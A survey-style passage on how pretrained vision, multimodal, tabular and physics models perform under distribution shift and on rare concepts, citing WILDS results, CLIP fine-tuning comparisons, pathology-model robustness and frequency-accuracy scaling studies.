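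A cleaner comparison puts the same animal on different backgrounds. The older Waterbirds test does this by placing birds on land or water. *Perceptual Grouping in Contrastive Vision-Language Models* (2022) reports that OpenAI's CLIP recognised 88.3% of waterbirds on water and 70.1% on land. Neither pose nor selection by a CLIP model explains this difference, but the images are composites rather than natural photographs. Agarwal and colleagues used an image generator to put objects from 33 ImageNet classes on 20 backgrounds each. CLIP's accuracy fell by an average of 23.8 points, with almost no fall for some classes and more than 50 points for others. The editing may also have changed the objects, so part of the average fall may not be due to the backgrounds.

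CLIP may still depend on such cues less than simpler classifiers do. *From What to How* (2025) found that CLIP was better than linear classifiers at distinguishing images of a class from images that contain only a cue for that class, and that larger CLIP models did better than smaller ones. CLIP did much worse with ambiguous names and with text in the image.

### Familiar objects with the wrong count

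Multimodal language models can also be misled by facts they have learned about the objects in a picture. In *Vision Language Models are Biased*, Vo, Dang and colleagues (2025) altered pictures of familiar things to make the usual facts false, for instance by adding a fifth leg to a puma or a fourth stripe to an Adidas logo. They made the pictures with image generators or code, checked them by hand, and asked models neutral questions such as "How many legs does this animal have?" The table gives the average accuracy of five leading models of early 2025: Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini.

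| Subject | Alteration | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Animals | One extra leg | 2.1 |
| Car and shoe logos | A changed number of stripes, circles or similar parts | 6.1 |
| Flags | One star or stripe more or fewer | 9.3 |
| Chess pieces | One piece missing or replaced | 26.3 |
| Game boards | One row or column more or fewer | 2.3 |
| Optical illusions | Original and altered versions, with opposite answers | 50.9 |
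| Patterned grids | One cell that breaks the pattern | 22.4 |

The models' overall average accuracy was 17.05%, although they answered every question about the unaltered pictures correctly. They scored 50.9% on the illusion questions, which is no better than guessing because each question has only two possible answers. In 75.7% of cases, the models gave the answer that would have been right for the usual object or pattern. People working under a time limit scored between about 45% and 96%.

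A simple classifier trained on the vision encoders' output could tell the leg counts apart with 95.26% accuracy, so the encoders captured this information but the models did not use it. This counts against missing training coverage as the explanation for these errors, even though a five-legged puma is unfamiliar as well as misleading. Removing the background more than doubled average accuracy to 38.1%, and writing the subject's name on the picture lowered accuracy by 2 to 6 points. Both results fit the explanation that recognising the subject prompts the usual answer.

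Vo and colleagues found that larger models tended to do worse within two families of open models, Pixtral and Qwen2.5-VL. On some of the questions, longer reasoning raised accuracy to about 40%, but accuracy fell again as the reasoning grew longer still. Telling models to double-check their answers helped only slightly. Models trained specifically to count averaged 36.0%, so targeted training helped more than general ability did.

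Newer models do better. In *Beyond Perception Errors* (2026), GPT-5.2 scored 35.7% on the altered game boards and 33.1% on the logos, compared with zero and 12.1% for GPT-4.1. GPT-5.2 still gave the usual but wrong answer for 56.5% of the boards and 63.8% of the logos. AnotherWrapper (2026), an index of model scores, lists a much higher score of 83.6% for Seed 2.1 Pro on the whole test, but this figure is second-hand and needs confirmation. If it is right, the failure is not a fixed limit of such models. However, the test has been public since 2025, so developers may have trained on similar pictures.

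## Specialised real-world data where pretraining helped less

Vo and colleagues deliberately altered their images of pumas and logos, but pretrained models also lose accuracy on unaltered data in fields such as ecology, satellite mapping and pathology. ImageNet and the tests built around it mostly show everyday things that people often photograph, draw and describe online. High scores on these tests may be a poor guide to how well a model identifies an antelope in an infrared picture or finds a tumour in a stained slice of tissue.

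### The WILDS collection

*WILDS* (Koh, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020) contains ten datasets, assembled with the help of experts who had encountered distribution shift in their own work. Each dataset is divided into domains, such as hospitals, cameras or countries. The table gives scores for models trained in the ordinary way, by minimising average error on the training data. All scores are percentages except PovertyMap's, which are correlations.

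| Dataset | Task | What the shifted score tests | Measure | ID | OOD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| iWildCam | Name the animal | New cameras | Macro F1 | 47.0 | 31.0 |
| Camelyon17 | Detect tumour tissue | A new hospital | Accuracy | 93.2 | 70.3 |
| RxRx1 | Identify the genetic treatment of cells | New experimental batches | Accuracy | 39.8 | 29.9 |
| OGB-MolPCBA | Predict the activity of molecules | New molecular structures | Average precision | 34.4 | 27.2 |
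| GlobalWheat | Find heads of wheat | New countries | Accuracy | 63.3 | 49.6 |
| CivilComments | Detect toxic comments | Comments that mention particular groups of people | Worst-group accuracy | 92.2 | 56.0 |
| FMoW | Classify land use | Later years | Worst-region accuracy | 48.6 | 32.3 |
| PovertyMap | Estimate wealth from satellite images | New countries | Correlation, worse of town and country | 0.60 | 0.45 |
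| Amazon | Predict star ratings | New reviewers | Accuracy for the 10th-percentile reviewer | 71.9 | 53.8 |
| Py150 | Complete program code | New code collections | Accuracy on method and class names | 75.4 | 67.9 |

For CivilComments and Amazon, the ID column gives average accuracy, so their gaps compare the average with the worst-served groups or reviewers.

Koh and colleagues chose datasets on which accuracy falls a lot, so these gaps are not typical of all real shifts. They left out several real shifts that reduced accuracy only slightly, including object recognition in driving scenes from different places and Yelp reviews by different users. WILDS can therefore show that some real shifts are severe, but it can't be used to estimate how common severe shifts are.

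Accuracy can also drop because the new data are harder rather than unfamiliar. For example, any model will miss more wheat heads where the wheat grows more densely. When possible, Koh and colleagues therefore trained a second model on a mixture that included data from the test domains, and scored both models on the same test data. The ID scores for FMoW, GlobalWheat, PovertyMap and RxRx1 come from models trained on such mixtures.

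### Cameras, satellites and hospitals

iWildCam contains 203,029 pictures from 323 camera traps in several countries. The training set comes from 243 of these cameras and the OOD test set from 48 others, while the ID test uses pictures taken on other days by the training cameras. There are 182 classes, one of which is "empty". The commonest animals include the ocellated turkey, the great curassow and the black-fronted duiker.

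Ecologists often care most about rare species, so the main measure, macro F1, gives each species equal weight. It is the average over all classes of the F1 score, 2PR / (P + R), where precision P is the share of the model's identifications of a species that are correct, and recall R is the share of that species' pictures that the model finds. Macro F1 fell by 16 points at the new cameras, but average accuracy fell only from 75.7% to 71.6%. This suggests that rarer species account for much of the drop in macro F1, although the two test sets also differ in which species they contain and in how many pictures are empty.

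In FMoW (Functional Map of the World), a model sorts satellite images into 62 kinds of building or land use. It trains on 76,863 images from 2002 to 2013, and the OOD test has 22,108 images from 2016 to 2018. The score is the model's accuracy in the region where it does worst, out of five. One model correctly classified 55.3% of the later images from the Americas but only 32.8% of those from Africa, which has far fewer training images.

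This regional weakness was much worse on later images. Accuracy in the worst region was 57.4% on held-out images from the training years, but 32.3% on later images. When the training mixture included later images, accuracy on later images was 48.6%. Up to about a third of the drop from 57.4% to 32.3% may therefore be due to harder images, and the rest to the shift.

Camelyon17 consists of about 450,000 small patches cut from 50 slides of lymph-node tissue, ten from each of five Dutch hospitals. The model must decide whether the centre of a patch contains tumour. Three hospitals supply the training data, and a fourth supplies the data for choosing settings. Koh and colleagues chose the fifth as the test hospital because its slides looked the most different. Accuracy was 84.9% at the fourth hospital and 70.3% at the fifth, where it varied widely between training runs that differed only in their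 random starting point. Miller and colleagues later found that ID accuracy does not predict accuracy at the fifth hospital.

Adding a small amount of data from the test hospital improved accuracy. When Koh and colleagues moved one of the hospital's ten slides into the training set, accuracy on the other nine rose from 71.0% to 82.9%.

### Methods made for shift, and data without labels

Koh and colleagues also tried three training methods that use the domain labels to handle distribution shift. CORAL penalises differences between domains in the mean and covariance of the model's features. IRM penalises features that would need a different final classifier in each domain. Group DRO minimises the error on the domain where the model currently does worst. None clearly beat ordinary training on iWildCam, FMoW or Camelyon17, and IRM halved the iWildCam score to 15.1.

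CivilComments was the exception, with Group DRO raising worst-group accuracy from 56.0% to 70.0%. But training on toxic and non-toxic comments equally often was enough on its own to reach 69.2%.

Unlabelled data are another possible remedy, since cameras, satellites and hospitals produce far more images than experts can label. *Extending the WILDS Benchmark for Unsupervised Adaptation* (Sagawa, Koh and colleagues, 2021) added 14.5 million unlabelled examples to eight of the ten datasets. The experiments used unlabelled images from the test years for FMoW and from the test hospital for Camelyon17. For iWildCam, they used images from 3,215 additional cameras, none of them in the test set.

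Noisy Student and SwAV did best. Noisy Student trains a model on the labelled data, uses it to predict labels for the unlabelled images, and then trains a second model on distorted images from both sets. SwAV pretrains a network to sort the unlabelled images into clusters, with distorted copies of the same image in the same cluster, and then fine-tunes it on the labelled data. The table shows OOD scores, using the same measures as before.

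| Training | iWildCam | FMoW | Camelyon17 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, without distorted images | 30.6 | 33.7 | 70.8 |
| Ordinary, with distorted images | 32.2 | 34.8 | 82.0 |
| Noisy Student | 32.1 | 37.8 | 86.7 |
| SwAV | 29.0 | 36.3 | 91.4 |
| Best of four other methods | 31.9 | 34.6 | 77.9 |
| Ordinary, with true labels for the extra images | 44.0 | 58.7 | – |

On Camelyon17, SwAV nearly closed the gap between familiar and new hospitals, scoring 92.3% on the familiar ones. This was a clear success for pretraining, but it required images from the hospital where the model would be used. Noisy Student's gain on FMoW was small, and no method helped on iWildCam. On the other five datasets, no method beat ordinary training by more than random variation.

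Poor implementation is unlikely to explain these methods' weak results on field data. When Sagawa and colleagues ran the same methods on a shift from photographs to sketches, all but CORAL beat ordinary training. Researchers who had tested only on sketches would have expected much better results on field data.

### What CLIP changed

Many of the networks in these experiments had already been pretrained on ImageNet or, for text, on books and Wikipedia, and Sagawa and colleagues judged such broad pretraining insufficient for WILDS. CLIP's training data are far broader. *Sparse Autoencoders enable Robust and Interpretable Fine-tuning of CLIP models* (Morelli, Uselis and colleagues, 2026) reports how a mid-sized CLIP model performs on iWildCam and FMoW under several kinds of fine-tuning.

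SAE-FT first trains a sparse autoencoder, a small network that represents each of CLIP's image vectors as a combination of a few features, such as one for ladders, from a large learned set. Fine-tuning then penalises changes that these features cannot express and the use of features that were inactive in the original model. As a result, CLIP adapts mainly by reweighting its existing features.

The first two rows of the next table come from Sagawa and colleagues, and the rest come from Morelli and colleagues. As described earlier, FLYP keeps CLIP's pretraining loss, and WiSE-FT averages CLIP's weights.

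| Model | iWildCam, known cameras | iWildCam, new cameras | FMoW, worst region in later years |
|---|---|---|---|
| WILDS network, ordinary training | 47.0 | 32.2 | 34.8 |
| WILDS network, with labels for the extra images | 54.6 | 44.0 | 58.7 |
| CLIP, zero-shot | 8.7 | 11.0 | 18.7 |
| CLIP, ordinary fine-tuning | 47.2 | 35.6 | 40.2 |
| CLIP, FLYP | 48.5 | 36.6 | 40.1 |
| CLIP, WiSE-FT with equal weights | 38.6 | 30.8 | 40.3 |
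| CLIP, SAE-FT | 49.6 | 38.1 | 42.8 |

Zero-shot CLIP does slightly better on images from the new cameras than on images from the known ones, as one might expect of a model fine-tuned on neither. But its F1 of 11 is too low to be useful to an ecologist.

After ordinary fine-tuning on iWildCam, CLIP scores almost the same as the WILDS network at known cameras (47.2 against 47.0), so the two can be compared directly. At new cameras CLIP leads by 3.4 points, far less than zero-shot CLIP's lead on sketches and ObjectNet. Fine-tuning may have reduced CLIP's advantage on iWildCam, but zero-shot use is not a practical alternative there. The two networks also differ in design, so pretraining may not account for the whole 3.4 points.

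Correctly labelled pictures from additional cameras helped much more. They raised the score of the WILDS network for iWildCam, a ResNet-50 pretrained only on ImageNet, by 11.8 points at the test cameras, to 44.0. That is higher than any CLIP result in the table, even though CLIP was pretrained on 400 million captioned images from the web.

CLIP helped somewhat more on FMoW. Accuracy in the worst region rose from 34.8% to 40.2% with ordinary fine-tuning and to 42.8% with SAE-FT. The drop in accuracy from familiar data is hard to measure because Morelli and colleagues report average accuracy for the training years (69.2% for SAE-FT) but worst-region accuracy for the later ones.

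The choice of fine-tuning method mattered less than the choice of data. On FMoW, a plain penalty on the distance between the new and original image vectors tied with SAE-FT. At new cameras, SAE-FT beat the next-best method by one point, but the standard deviation of its score across three training runs was 1.6 points. An equal average of CLIP's weights from before and after fine-tuning, which worked well on ImageNet, lowered the iWildCam score by almost 5 points. That average includes the original model, which can barely do the task. Wortsman and colleagues had reported gains from averaging on camera traps, so the result may depend on the size of the model. A larger or newer model might also score higher throughout.

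### Pathology models that recognise the hospital

One response is to pretrain on specialised data instead of web data. Pathologists now have *foundation models*, large networks pretrained on many tissue images and meant to serve many tasks. But medical centres differ in their stains, scanners and laboratory procedures, so such a model may represent where a slide was made as well as what it shows.

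De Jong and colleagues (2025), in *Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences*, tested ten public models. They introduced a robustness index, which measures how far similarity between images' vectors reflects shared biology rather than a shared medical centre. All ten models strongly represented the medical centre, which was easier to predict from their vectors than the type of cancer or the source of the tissue. *PANDA-PLUS-Bench* (2025), a test for prostate-cancer models, reports in its review of this work that a classifier could identify the centre with 93% to 99% accuracy for all but one model. It also reports that only Virchow2 had an index above 1.0, the point at which biology begins to outweigh the centre.

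A model's vectors can encode which hospital an image came from without causing errors, because a classifier trained on them might ignore that information. De Jong and colleagues therefore examined the mistakes of such classifiers and traced them to images of other cancer types from the same hospital. If a hospital supplied mostly lung tumours to the training data, the classifier may label a breast tumour from that hospital as a lung tumour. By the rule of thumb of Cohen-Wang and colleagues, pretraining should not be expected to remove this kind of misleading cue.

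Pathology models pretrained on more data tended to be more robust. According to *PANDA-PLUS-Bench*, Kömen and colleagues evaluated 20 models and found robustness scores from 0.463 to 0.877, with a correlation of 0.692 between a model's score and the size of its training set. The models presumably differ in other ways too, so the correlation does not prove that more slides caused the improvement, but it is fair evidence that scale helps within this field. No model was fully robust. Even together, standardising the colours of the slides and correcting the vectors for differences between centres did not eliminate the loss of accuracy.

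Researchers have continued to work on the problem. *Robustifying pathology foundation models via fine-tuning* (2026) fine-tunes ten pathology models, including Virchow2, to make them more robust, and tests them on PathoROB, which has 28 biological classes from 34 medical centres.

### Tables and simulated physics

Researchers have also pretrained models on data other than images. Tabular foundation models make predictions from tables, such as a bank's records of its borrowers. The user gives the model labelled rows as context, and it predicts the labels of new rows without further training. Some of these models were pretrained on real tables, and others on millions of artificial ones.

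Loza, Chushig-Muzo and colleagues (2026) tested nine tabular foundation models on three shifts in *Empirical Evaluation of Out-Of-Distribution Performance of Tabular Foundation Models*. The models predicted whether borrowers repay a home loan, when the proportion who repay differs between training and test data; whether children have high blood lead levels, when household poverty differs; and whether people in the southern United States vote, when the models were trained on other regions. The researchers measured performance by ROC-AUC, the probability that a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one.

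Models with higher in-distribution (ID) scores generally had higher out-of-distribution (OOD) scores, as in the linear trend for image models. The gap between a model's ID and OOD scores ranged from 0.003 to 0.060. Models pretrained on real tables had the highest OOD scores on average, but their average gap was no smaller (0.019, compared with 0.012 for models pretrained on artificial tables). Better pretraining therefore seems to have raised both ID and OOD accuracy without adding robustness.

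This evidence is limited. The in-distribution test set for home loans has only 278 rows, so chance alone can move ROC-AUC by about 0.03, which is as large as many of the gaps. Two of the nine models were too resource-intensive to run on the voting data. Loza and colleagues also contradict themselves in places, saying both that every model did worse under shift and that some improved slightly.

Physics foundation models predict how a physical system, such as a fluid or a wave, will develop. *Do Physics Foundation Models Learn Generalizable Physics?* (Chu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested five model designs on predicting the next ten frames of a simulation from the previous five. For each of eight kinds of equation, the researchers varied how fast the system changed between frames and how complicated its starting state was. This gave 25 conditions per kind, of which training covered only three.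 Because the shifts are simulated and controlled, they are at best an analogy for natural ones.

Chu and colleagues found that pretraining did not reliably help. Compared with training models of the same size from scratch, it made predictions worse in 15 of the 40 combinations of model design and equation (37.5%). Larger pretrained models did worse than the smallest one in a quarter of the comparisons. Changes in speed harmed predictions much more than changes in the starting state, and in the hardest conditions the error was seven or eight times as large as in the conditions the models were trained on.

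Training on more complex simulations lowered the error in trained conditions but increased the relative damage from a shift, meaning the error under shift divided by the error in trained conditions. The lower error in trained conditions partly explains the increase, because the ratio rises whenever that error falls proportionally more than the error under shift, even if both fall.

### Why these fields differ

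Pretraining may have helped less here because the web contains few pictures of this kind. Infrared photographs of duikers and images of stained lymph nodes are surely rarer online than photographs of bananas, and CLIP's low zero-shot scores fit this explanation. Still, Sagawa and colleagues had over 800,000 additional camera-trap pictures for iWildCam, and these raised the score only when they came with labels. But unlabelled pictures were very useful on Camelyon17.

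The difference probably comes from what changes between the training and test images. Hospitals in Camelyon17 differ mainly in staining, and a network can learn the range of colours from images that aren't labelled for tumours. This would also explain why distorting the training images, including their colours, raised accuracy by 11 points on Camelyon17 but by less than two on iWildCam. In iWildCam, images from new cameras differ in background, camera angle and the animals they show. Koh and colleagues suspect that models learn to associate particular species with particular locations. Labelled images from thousands of cameras break that association because they show the same species against many backgrounds.

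Another possible cause is that the differences between classes are fine. Noda, Miyai and colleagues (2025) partly tested this in *A Benchmark and Evaluation for Real-World Out-of-Distribution Detection Using Vision-Language Models*, using CLIP on half of the classes in each dataset. The table shows percentage accuracy. The second row is for the best method of learning a better prompt from 16 labelled images per class.

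| Use of CLIP | iWildCam, known cameras | iWildCam, new cameras | FMoW, training years | FMoW, later years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot | 7.6 | 14.7 | 20.1 | 22.6 |
| Prompt learned from 16 images per class | 45.4 | 43.1 | 38.6 | 40.3 |

Random guessing would give about 1% accuracy on the 91 animals and 3% on the 31 kinds of land use. The large gain from so few examples suggests that CLIP's image vectors already distinguished many of the animals, and that part of the zero-shot failure came from matching bare species names to pictures. The best method was still wrong on more than half of the pictures, so the classes may also be hard to tell apart.

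These models also lost almost no average accuracy, the metric Noda and colleagues used, on images from new cameras or later years. The original WILDS network barely lost any either, so this result doesn't show that a learned prompt solves the problem. The losses that matter to ecologists and to users in Africa appear in macro F1 and worst-region accuracy.

The biggest difference from everyday photographs may be that these data need expert labels. A person who posts a picture of a banana usually knows what it is, so captions provide roughly correct labels with no extra work. Pathologists have to mark tumours by hand, land-use labels combine maps with expert judgement, measures of poverty require household surveys, and labelling a molecule can require a laboratory experiment. Even experts' labels contain errors. Some ecologists give every frame in a burst of camera-trap pictures the same species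 label, even frames taken after the animal has left, which limits the score any model can reach.

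## Rare concepts: how accuracy depends on frequency in the training data

CLIP does badly on animals such as duikers, possibly because the web has few pictures of them. Researchers can test this explanation by counting how often each concept occurs in a model's training data and comparing the counts with the model's accuracy. A *concept* in this work is usually a kind of thing, such as an ocarina or a night snake. Styles, such as sketches, do not count as concepts, and neither do rare events, which may involve only familiar objects.

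### The long tail of web data

People publish far more pictures of dogs than of most snakes, so a collection of billions of images may contain only a handful of pictures of some species. In *Dynamic Cluster Data Sampling for Efficient and Long-Tail-Aware Vision-Language Pre-training* (2026), Liang, Liu and colleagues grouped DataComp, a public collection of captioned web images, into 50,000 clusters of similar pictures. The average cluster held about 12,000 images, but some held more than a million and others fewer than 1,000.

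Collecting data by search query doesn't remove the imbalance, because capping the number of results per query limits common images without adding rare ones. MetaCLIP, a later model, used the same cap as OpenAI's CLIP, 20,000 image-text pairs per query. Parashar, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *The Neglected Tails in Vision-Language Models*, found from MetaCLIP's statistics that queries averaged only about 1,200 pairs. More than half had fewer than 50, including "tailed frog", "poke bonnet" (a hat) and "gyromitra" (a fungus).

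Another collection from the web will probably lack the same concepts. *No "Zero-Shot" Without Exponential Data* (Udandarao, Prabhu and colleagues, 2024) compared four collections of 3 million to 400 million image-text pairs, gathered and filtered in different ways. The correlations between their concept counts ranged from 0.63 to 0.97.

### A constant gain for each tenfold increase

Udandarao and colleagues took 4,029 concepts from 27 test datasets and counted the image-caption pairs in the training data that contained each one. They searched the captions with a word index and the images with RAM++, a program that tags the contents of pictures, and counted a pair only if the concept appeared in both. They then compared the counts with the performance of 10 CLIP models and 24 image generators trained on five collections of such pairs.

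For the CLIP models, average accuracy on concepts of similar frequency rose roughly in a straight line with the logarithm of the count. If n is the number of training pairs that show a concept,

accuracy ≈ a + b · log₁₀(n)

Suppose the slope b were 8 percentage points, a value invented for illustration. Every tenfold increase in examples would then add 8 points of accuracy, and every doubling would add 2.4. Going from 40% to 80% would take five tenfold increases, or 100,000 times as many examples. A concept with 1,000 pictures would need 100 million, a quarter of all the images in LAION-400M. The formula also implies that enlarging the whole dataset tenfold would raise accuracy on every concept by the same 8 points, leaving the gap between rare and common concepts unchanged. The formula cannot hold at every frequency, because accuracy cannot exceed 100%.

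The trend held across network designs, prompts and performance measures, and when the researchers counted concepts only in captions or only in images. They also checked whether frequent concepts do better merely because the training data contain closer look-alikes of the test images. Following Mayilvahanan and colleagues, they removed the 50 million most similar images from a LAION set of 200 million and used a CLIP model trained on the rest. Accuracy fell considerably, but the trend remained. According to the paper's appendix, they measured similarity only to ImageNet's validation images, so this control is weaker for the other datasets.

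A more serious objection is that rare concepts may be harder for reasons besides their rarity. Many are bird species or aircraft variants that look much like other species or variants. Two further experiments make it less likely that this difficulty explains the whole trend. The trend held for models trained on 30 million artificial image-caption pairs, whose mix of concepts differs from the web's. It also held when six volunteers judged portraits that Stable Diffusion, an image generator, made of 360 public figures, although an obscure person's face is presumably no harder to draw than a famous person's.

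### A test made of rare concepts

Udandarao and colleagues built a test called Let It Wag! from 290 of the rarest concepts, including eggnog, wormsnake and tropical kingbird. It contains about 130,000 images, spread evenly over the concepts. They kept only images from after January 2023 to limit overlap with training data, and checked the labels by hand. All 40 CLIP models they tested scored lower on it than on ImageNet, by up to 20 points.

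The concept counts used in the test are imperfect. The red-necked grebe has a count of zero in LAION-400M, probably because the counting method missed it rather than because the dataset has no pictures of it. If the tagging program misses the same birds that CLIP misidentifies, the counts will be too low for difficult concepts, and the relation between frequency and accuracy will look stronger than it is. This can't be the whole explanation, because counts from captions alone gave the same trend.

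Rarity alone may not explain the lower scores on Let It Wag!, since ImageNet has fewer sets of near-identical classes. Among the larger models, each additional point on ImageNet came with about 1.58 additional points on Let It Wag!, so the gap narrowed as these models improved.

### Rare names and rare pictures

A model may have learned to recognise an object under a different name from the one in the test, so Parashar and colleagues counted synonyms. They asked ChatGPT for other names for each concept, found all captions containing one of them, and used another language model, Llama 2, to discard irrelevant matches, such as captions about Tiger Woods when counting tigers. Accuracy again rose with frequency, and was below 10% for more than ten ImageNet classes, including the night snake. GPT-4V also failed to recognise that snake and DALL-E 3 failed to draw it, though both were leading systems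 at the time.

The first remedy was to prompt CLIP with the most common synonym for each class name, such as "ATM" instead of "cash machine", which requires no training. The second was to retrieve 500 training images per class by their captions, train a linear classifier on CLIP's vectors for those images, and add its weights to those of the zero-shot classifier. Training took two minutes for ImageNet. The table shows average accuracy (%) over nine datasets, where rare classes are the least frequent fifth of each dataset's classes.

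| Method | LAION-400M, common | LAION-400M, rare | LAION-2B, common | LAION-2B, rare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's standard phrases | 65.7 | 52.5 | 68.6 | 58.4 |
| Commonest synonym | 67.8 | 56.9 | 69.8 | 61.8 |
| Retrieved images | 72.5 | 56.0 | 76.2 | 63.6 |

Synonyms helped rare classes most, so some of the errors came from using a rare name for something the model could already recognise. On flowers, many of which have several common names, accuracy rose from 68.0% to 76.6%. Retrieval also raised accuracy on rare classes, but it helped common classes more, so the gap grew. This may be because the collections don't contain 500 good pictures of some rare classes.

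### Larger models and larger datasets

With the standard phrases, moving from LAION-400M to LAION-2B, which is five times as large, raised accuracy by 5.9 points on rare classes and 2.9 on common ones. If the same slope applied to all concepts, the gains would have been equal. Accuracy on common concepts may already have been levelling off, in which case rare ones could catch up as datasets grow.

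Wen, Zhao and colleagues (2024) found in *What Makes CLIP More Robust to Long-Tailed Pre-Training Data?* that CLIP's accuracy depends less on class frequency than the accuracy of classifiers trained on labels does, and that the correlation weakens as the data grow. They attribute this to the training method. An ordinary ImageNet classifier compares every picture with all 1,000 classes, including all the common ones. CLIP compares a picture only with the captions in the same batch, and a batch of 1,024 pairs from ImageNet-Captions covers only about 600 classes, so a picture of a rare snake is compared with fewer common classes at a time. When Wen and colleagues gave an ordinary classifier a random subset of classes at each step, its predictions became about as balanced as those of a CLIP model trained on simple captions. More descriptive captions reduced CLIP's bias further. The contrastive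 method may therefore help with imbalance even if, as Fang and colleagues argued, it contributed little to robustness on the standard shifted tests.

Wang, Alabdulmohsin and colleagues (2025) trained vision-language models on 100 billion examples in *Scaling Pre-training to One Hundred Billion Data for Vision Language Models*. Performance levelled off on many common benchmarks centred on Western images, but it improved more substantially on tests of cultural diversity and also improved in languages with little training data. Filtering the data for quality with CLIP, which usually raises benchmark scores, could reduce the range of cultures represented. A developer who looked only at the common benchmarks might therefore stop adding data while more would still improve accuracy on rare concepts, or filter out examples of those concepts.

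A larger network does not always help rare concepts more than common ones. When Liang and colleagues moved to an image encoder with nearly three times as many parameters, accuracy rose by 5.3 points on ImageNet but only 2.4 on the Let It Wag! test set. They also shortened the captions for the larger model, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of network size.

### Rebalancing the training data

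Developers can also change how often the model sees each concept. Liang and colleagues cluster the training images and then draw from cluster i, which contains cᵢ images, a sample of size

Sᵢ = T · cᵢ^α / Σⱼ cⱼ^α

where T is the total number of images to draw. With α = 1, this is ordinary random sampling, and with α = 0 every cluster contributes equally. They use α = 0.2. If one cluster has a million images and another has 1,000, the larger one then contributes about four times as many images instead of 1,000 times as many. The program draws a new sample for each pass through the data and repeats images from small clusters when necessary.

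The next table uses figures from Liang and colleagues to compare models with the same image encoder. Accuracy is in per cent and the gap is in percentage points.

| Model | Training data | ImageNet | Let It Wag! | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's CLIP | 400 million private pairs | 68.3 | 37.9 | 30.4 |
| OpenCLIP | LAION-400M | 67.1 | 39.1 | 28.0 |
| MetaCLIP | 400 million pairs, capped per query | 70.8 | 46.5 | 24.3 |
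| LaCLIP | LAION-400M, captions rewritten by a language model | 69.4 | 48.4 | 21.0 |
| HQ-CLIP | Filtered DataComp, machine-written captions | 70.6 | 38.2 | 32.4 |
| Random sampling | Filtered DataComp | 64.5 | 35.5 | 29.0 |
| Cluster sampling, same amount of training | Filtered DataComp | 69.2 | 46.5 | 22.7 |
| Cluster sampling, longest training | Filtered DataComp | 72.6 | 52.0 | 20.6 |

Cluster sampling raised accuracy on rare concepts by 11 points over random sampling of a fixed half of the data, without adding any new pictures. Nearly 3 of those points came from drawing a new sample for each pass. So accuracy depends on both how often a model trains on a concept and how many different pictures of it exist. Even the best model in the table scores more than 20 points lower on rare concepts than on ImageNet.

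The most direct recent evidence on how steeply accuracy rises with frequency comes from ImageNet classes sorted by how often they appear in LAION-400M captions. Compared with a model trained on twice as many samples, a model trained with cluster sampling was more accurate on rare classes and only negligibly less accurate on common ones. Accuracy still rose with frequency, but less steeply. These were fairly small CLIP models, and outsiders can't count how often each class appears in the private training data of commercial models. *Why Do Vision Language Models Struggle To Recognize Human Emotions?* (2026) uses word frequency as a substitute. It reports that Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen2.5-VL did better on emotions whose names are more common in print, even though the test contained equal numbers of each emotion. Because word frequency is an indirect measure, the result suggests that newer multimodal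 models still have the bias but doesn't show how large it is.

Rebalancing can also reduce accuracy. In the comparison with random sampling, accuracy rose from 50.7% to 65.2% on bird species but fell from 83.7% to 74.7% on car models. The web has many car photographs, and sampling fewer of them may have removed detail the model needed to tell similar cars apart. Average accuracy on six tests of robustness, including ImageNet-R and ObjectNet, rose by 4.0 points, about as much as expected from the 4.7-point gain on ImageNet. Better coverage of rare concepts therefore seems to have added little effective robustness.

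Other developers now balance concepts too. *LLaVA-OneVision-1.5* (2025) describes a multimodal model whose developers sampled 85 million images, giving more weight to those with rare concepts. *Concept Aware Batch Sampling Improves Language Image Pretraining* (2026) reports that filling each training batch with as wide a range of concepts as possible improves results, especially on tests of rare concepts.

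### Synthetic data and new combinations

Designers who use artificial images can choose how often each concept appears. *Learning Vision from Models Rivals Learning Vision from Data* (2023) took 47% of its concepts from ImageNet's 1,000 classes and 5% from a list of aircraft. But some concepts are also rare in an image generator's own training data, and Udandarao and colleagues found that Stable Diffusion models often drew rare concepts wrongly, including the ocarina and a bird called chuck-will's-widow. Wrong pictures of a rare bird would make it more frequent in the training data without teaching a model what it looks like. Synthetic captions for real photographs avoid this problem, but their results are mixed. In the table above, LaCLIP scored 9.3 points higher than OpenCLIP on rare concepts, while HQ-CLIP scored lower on them than cluster sampling did on the same image collection.

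A model would need fewer examples if it could understand an unfamiliar scene as a combination of familiar objects. Wiedemer, Sharma and colleagues (2025), in *Pretraining Frequency Predicts Compositional Generalization of CLIP on Real-World Tasks*, tested CLIP on pairs of objects that never occurred together in its training data. They could accurately predict its performance from the frequency of each object separately, and concluded that it recombines objects it has learned. *Impact of Pretraining Word Co-occurrence on Compositional Generalization in Multimodal Models* gives a less favourable result. This 2025 paper measures how much more often two words occur together than chance would predict, using

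PMI(a, b) = log [ p(a, b) / (p(a) · p(b)) ]

On artificial images showing an ImageNet object with a second object, CLIP's accuracy had a correlation of 0.97 with this quantity and varied by 14 points. Both results could be true, since CLIP may recognise new combinations fairly well but still do better on common ones. The image generator may also have drawn unusual pairs less clearly, which would exaggerate the effect.

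### Rare facts in language models

Language models are also less accurate on facts that are rare in their training data. In *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2022) counted the training documents that mention both the subject of a question and its answer, such as Dante and Florence for a question about Dante's birthplace. The largest version of BLOOM, an open model with 176 billion parameters, answered about 25% of questions correctly when there were around 10 such documents and more than 55% when there were 10,000, a gain of about 10 points for each tenfold increase.

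The evidence that frequency causes this difference is stronger than it is for images. People given the relevant text answered the rare questions more accurately than the common ones, so the rare questions were not harder for them. Kandpal and colleagues also removed every document relevant to a selection of questions, which amounted to about 30% of the training data, and retrained a smaller model. Its accuracy dropped sharply on questions that originally had many relevant documents and hardly changed on those that had few.

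Kandpal and colleagues found that larger models were more accurate on rare facts, but that accuracy rose slowly with size. If the trend continued, a BLOOM model would need more than 10¹⁸ parameters to match people on questions with fewer than 100 relevant documents in the training data. That model would be millions of times larger than any they tested, and the paper's introduction gives a figure a thousand times smaller. The estimate is better evidence that accuracy improved slowly with size in 2022 than of how large later models would need to be. *Head-to-Tail* (2023) reported that GPT-4 was also less accurate about rare entities than about common ones, but GPT-4 is now an old model too.

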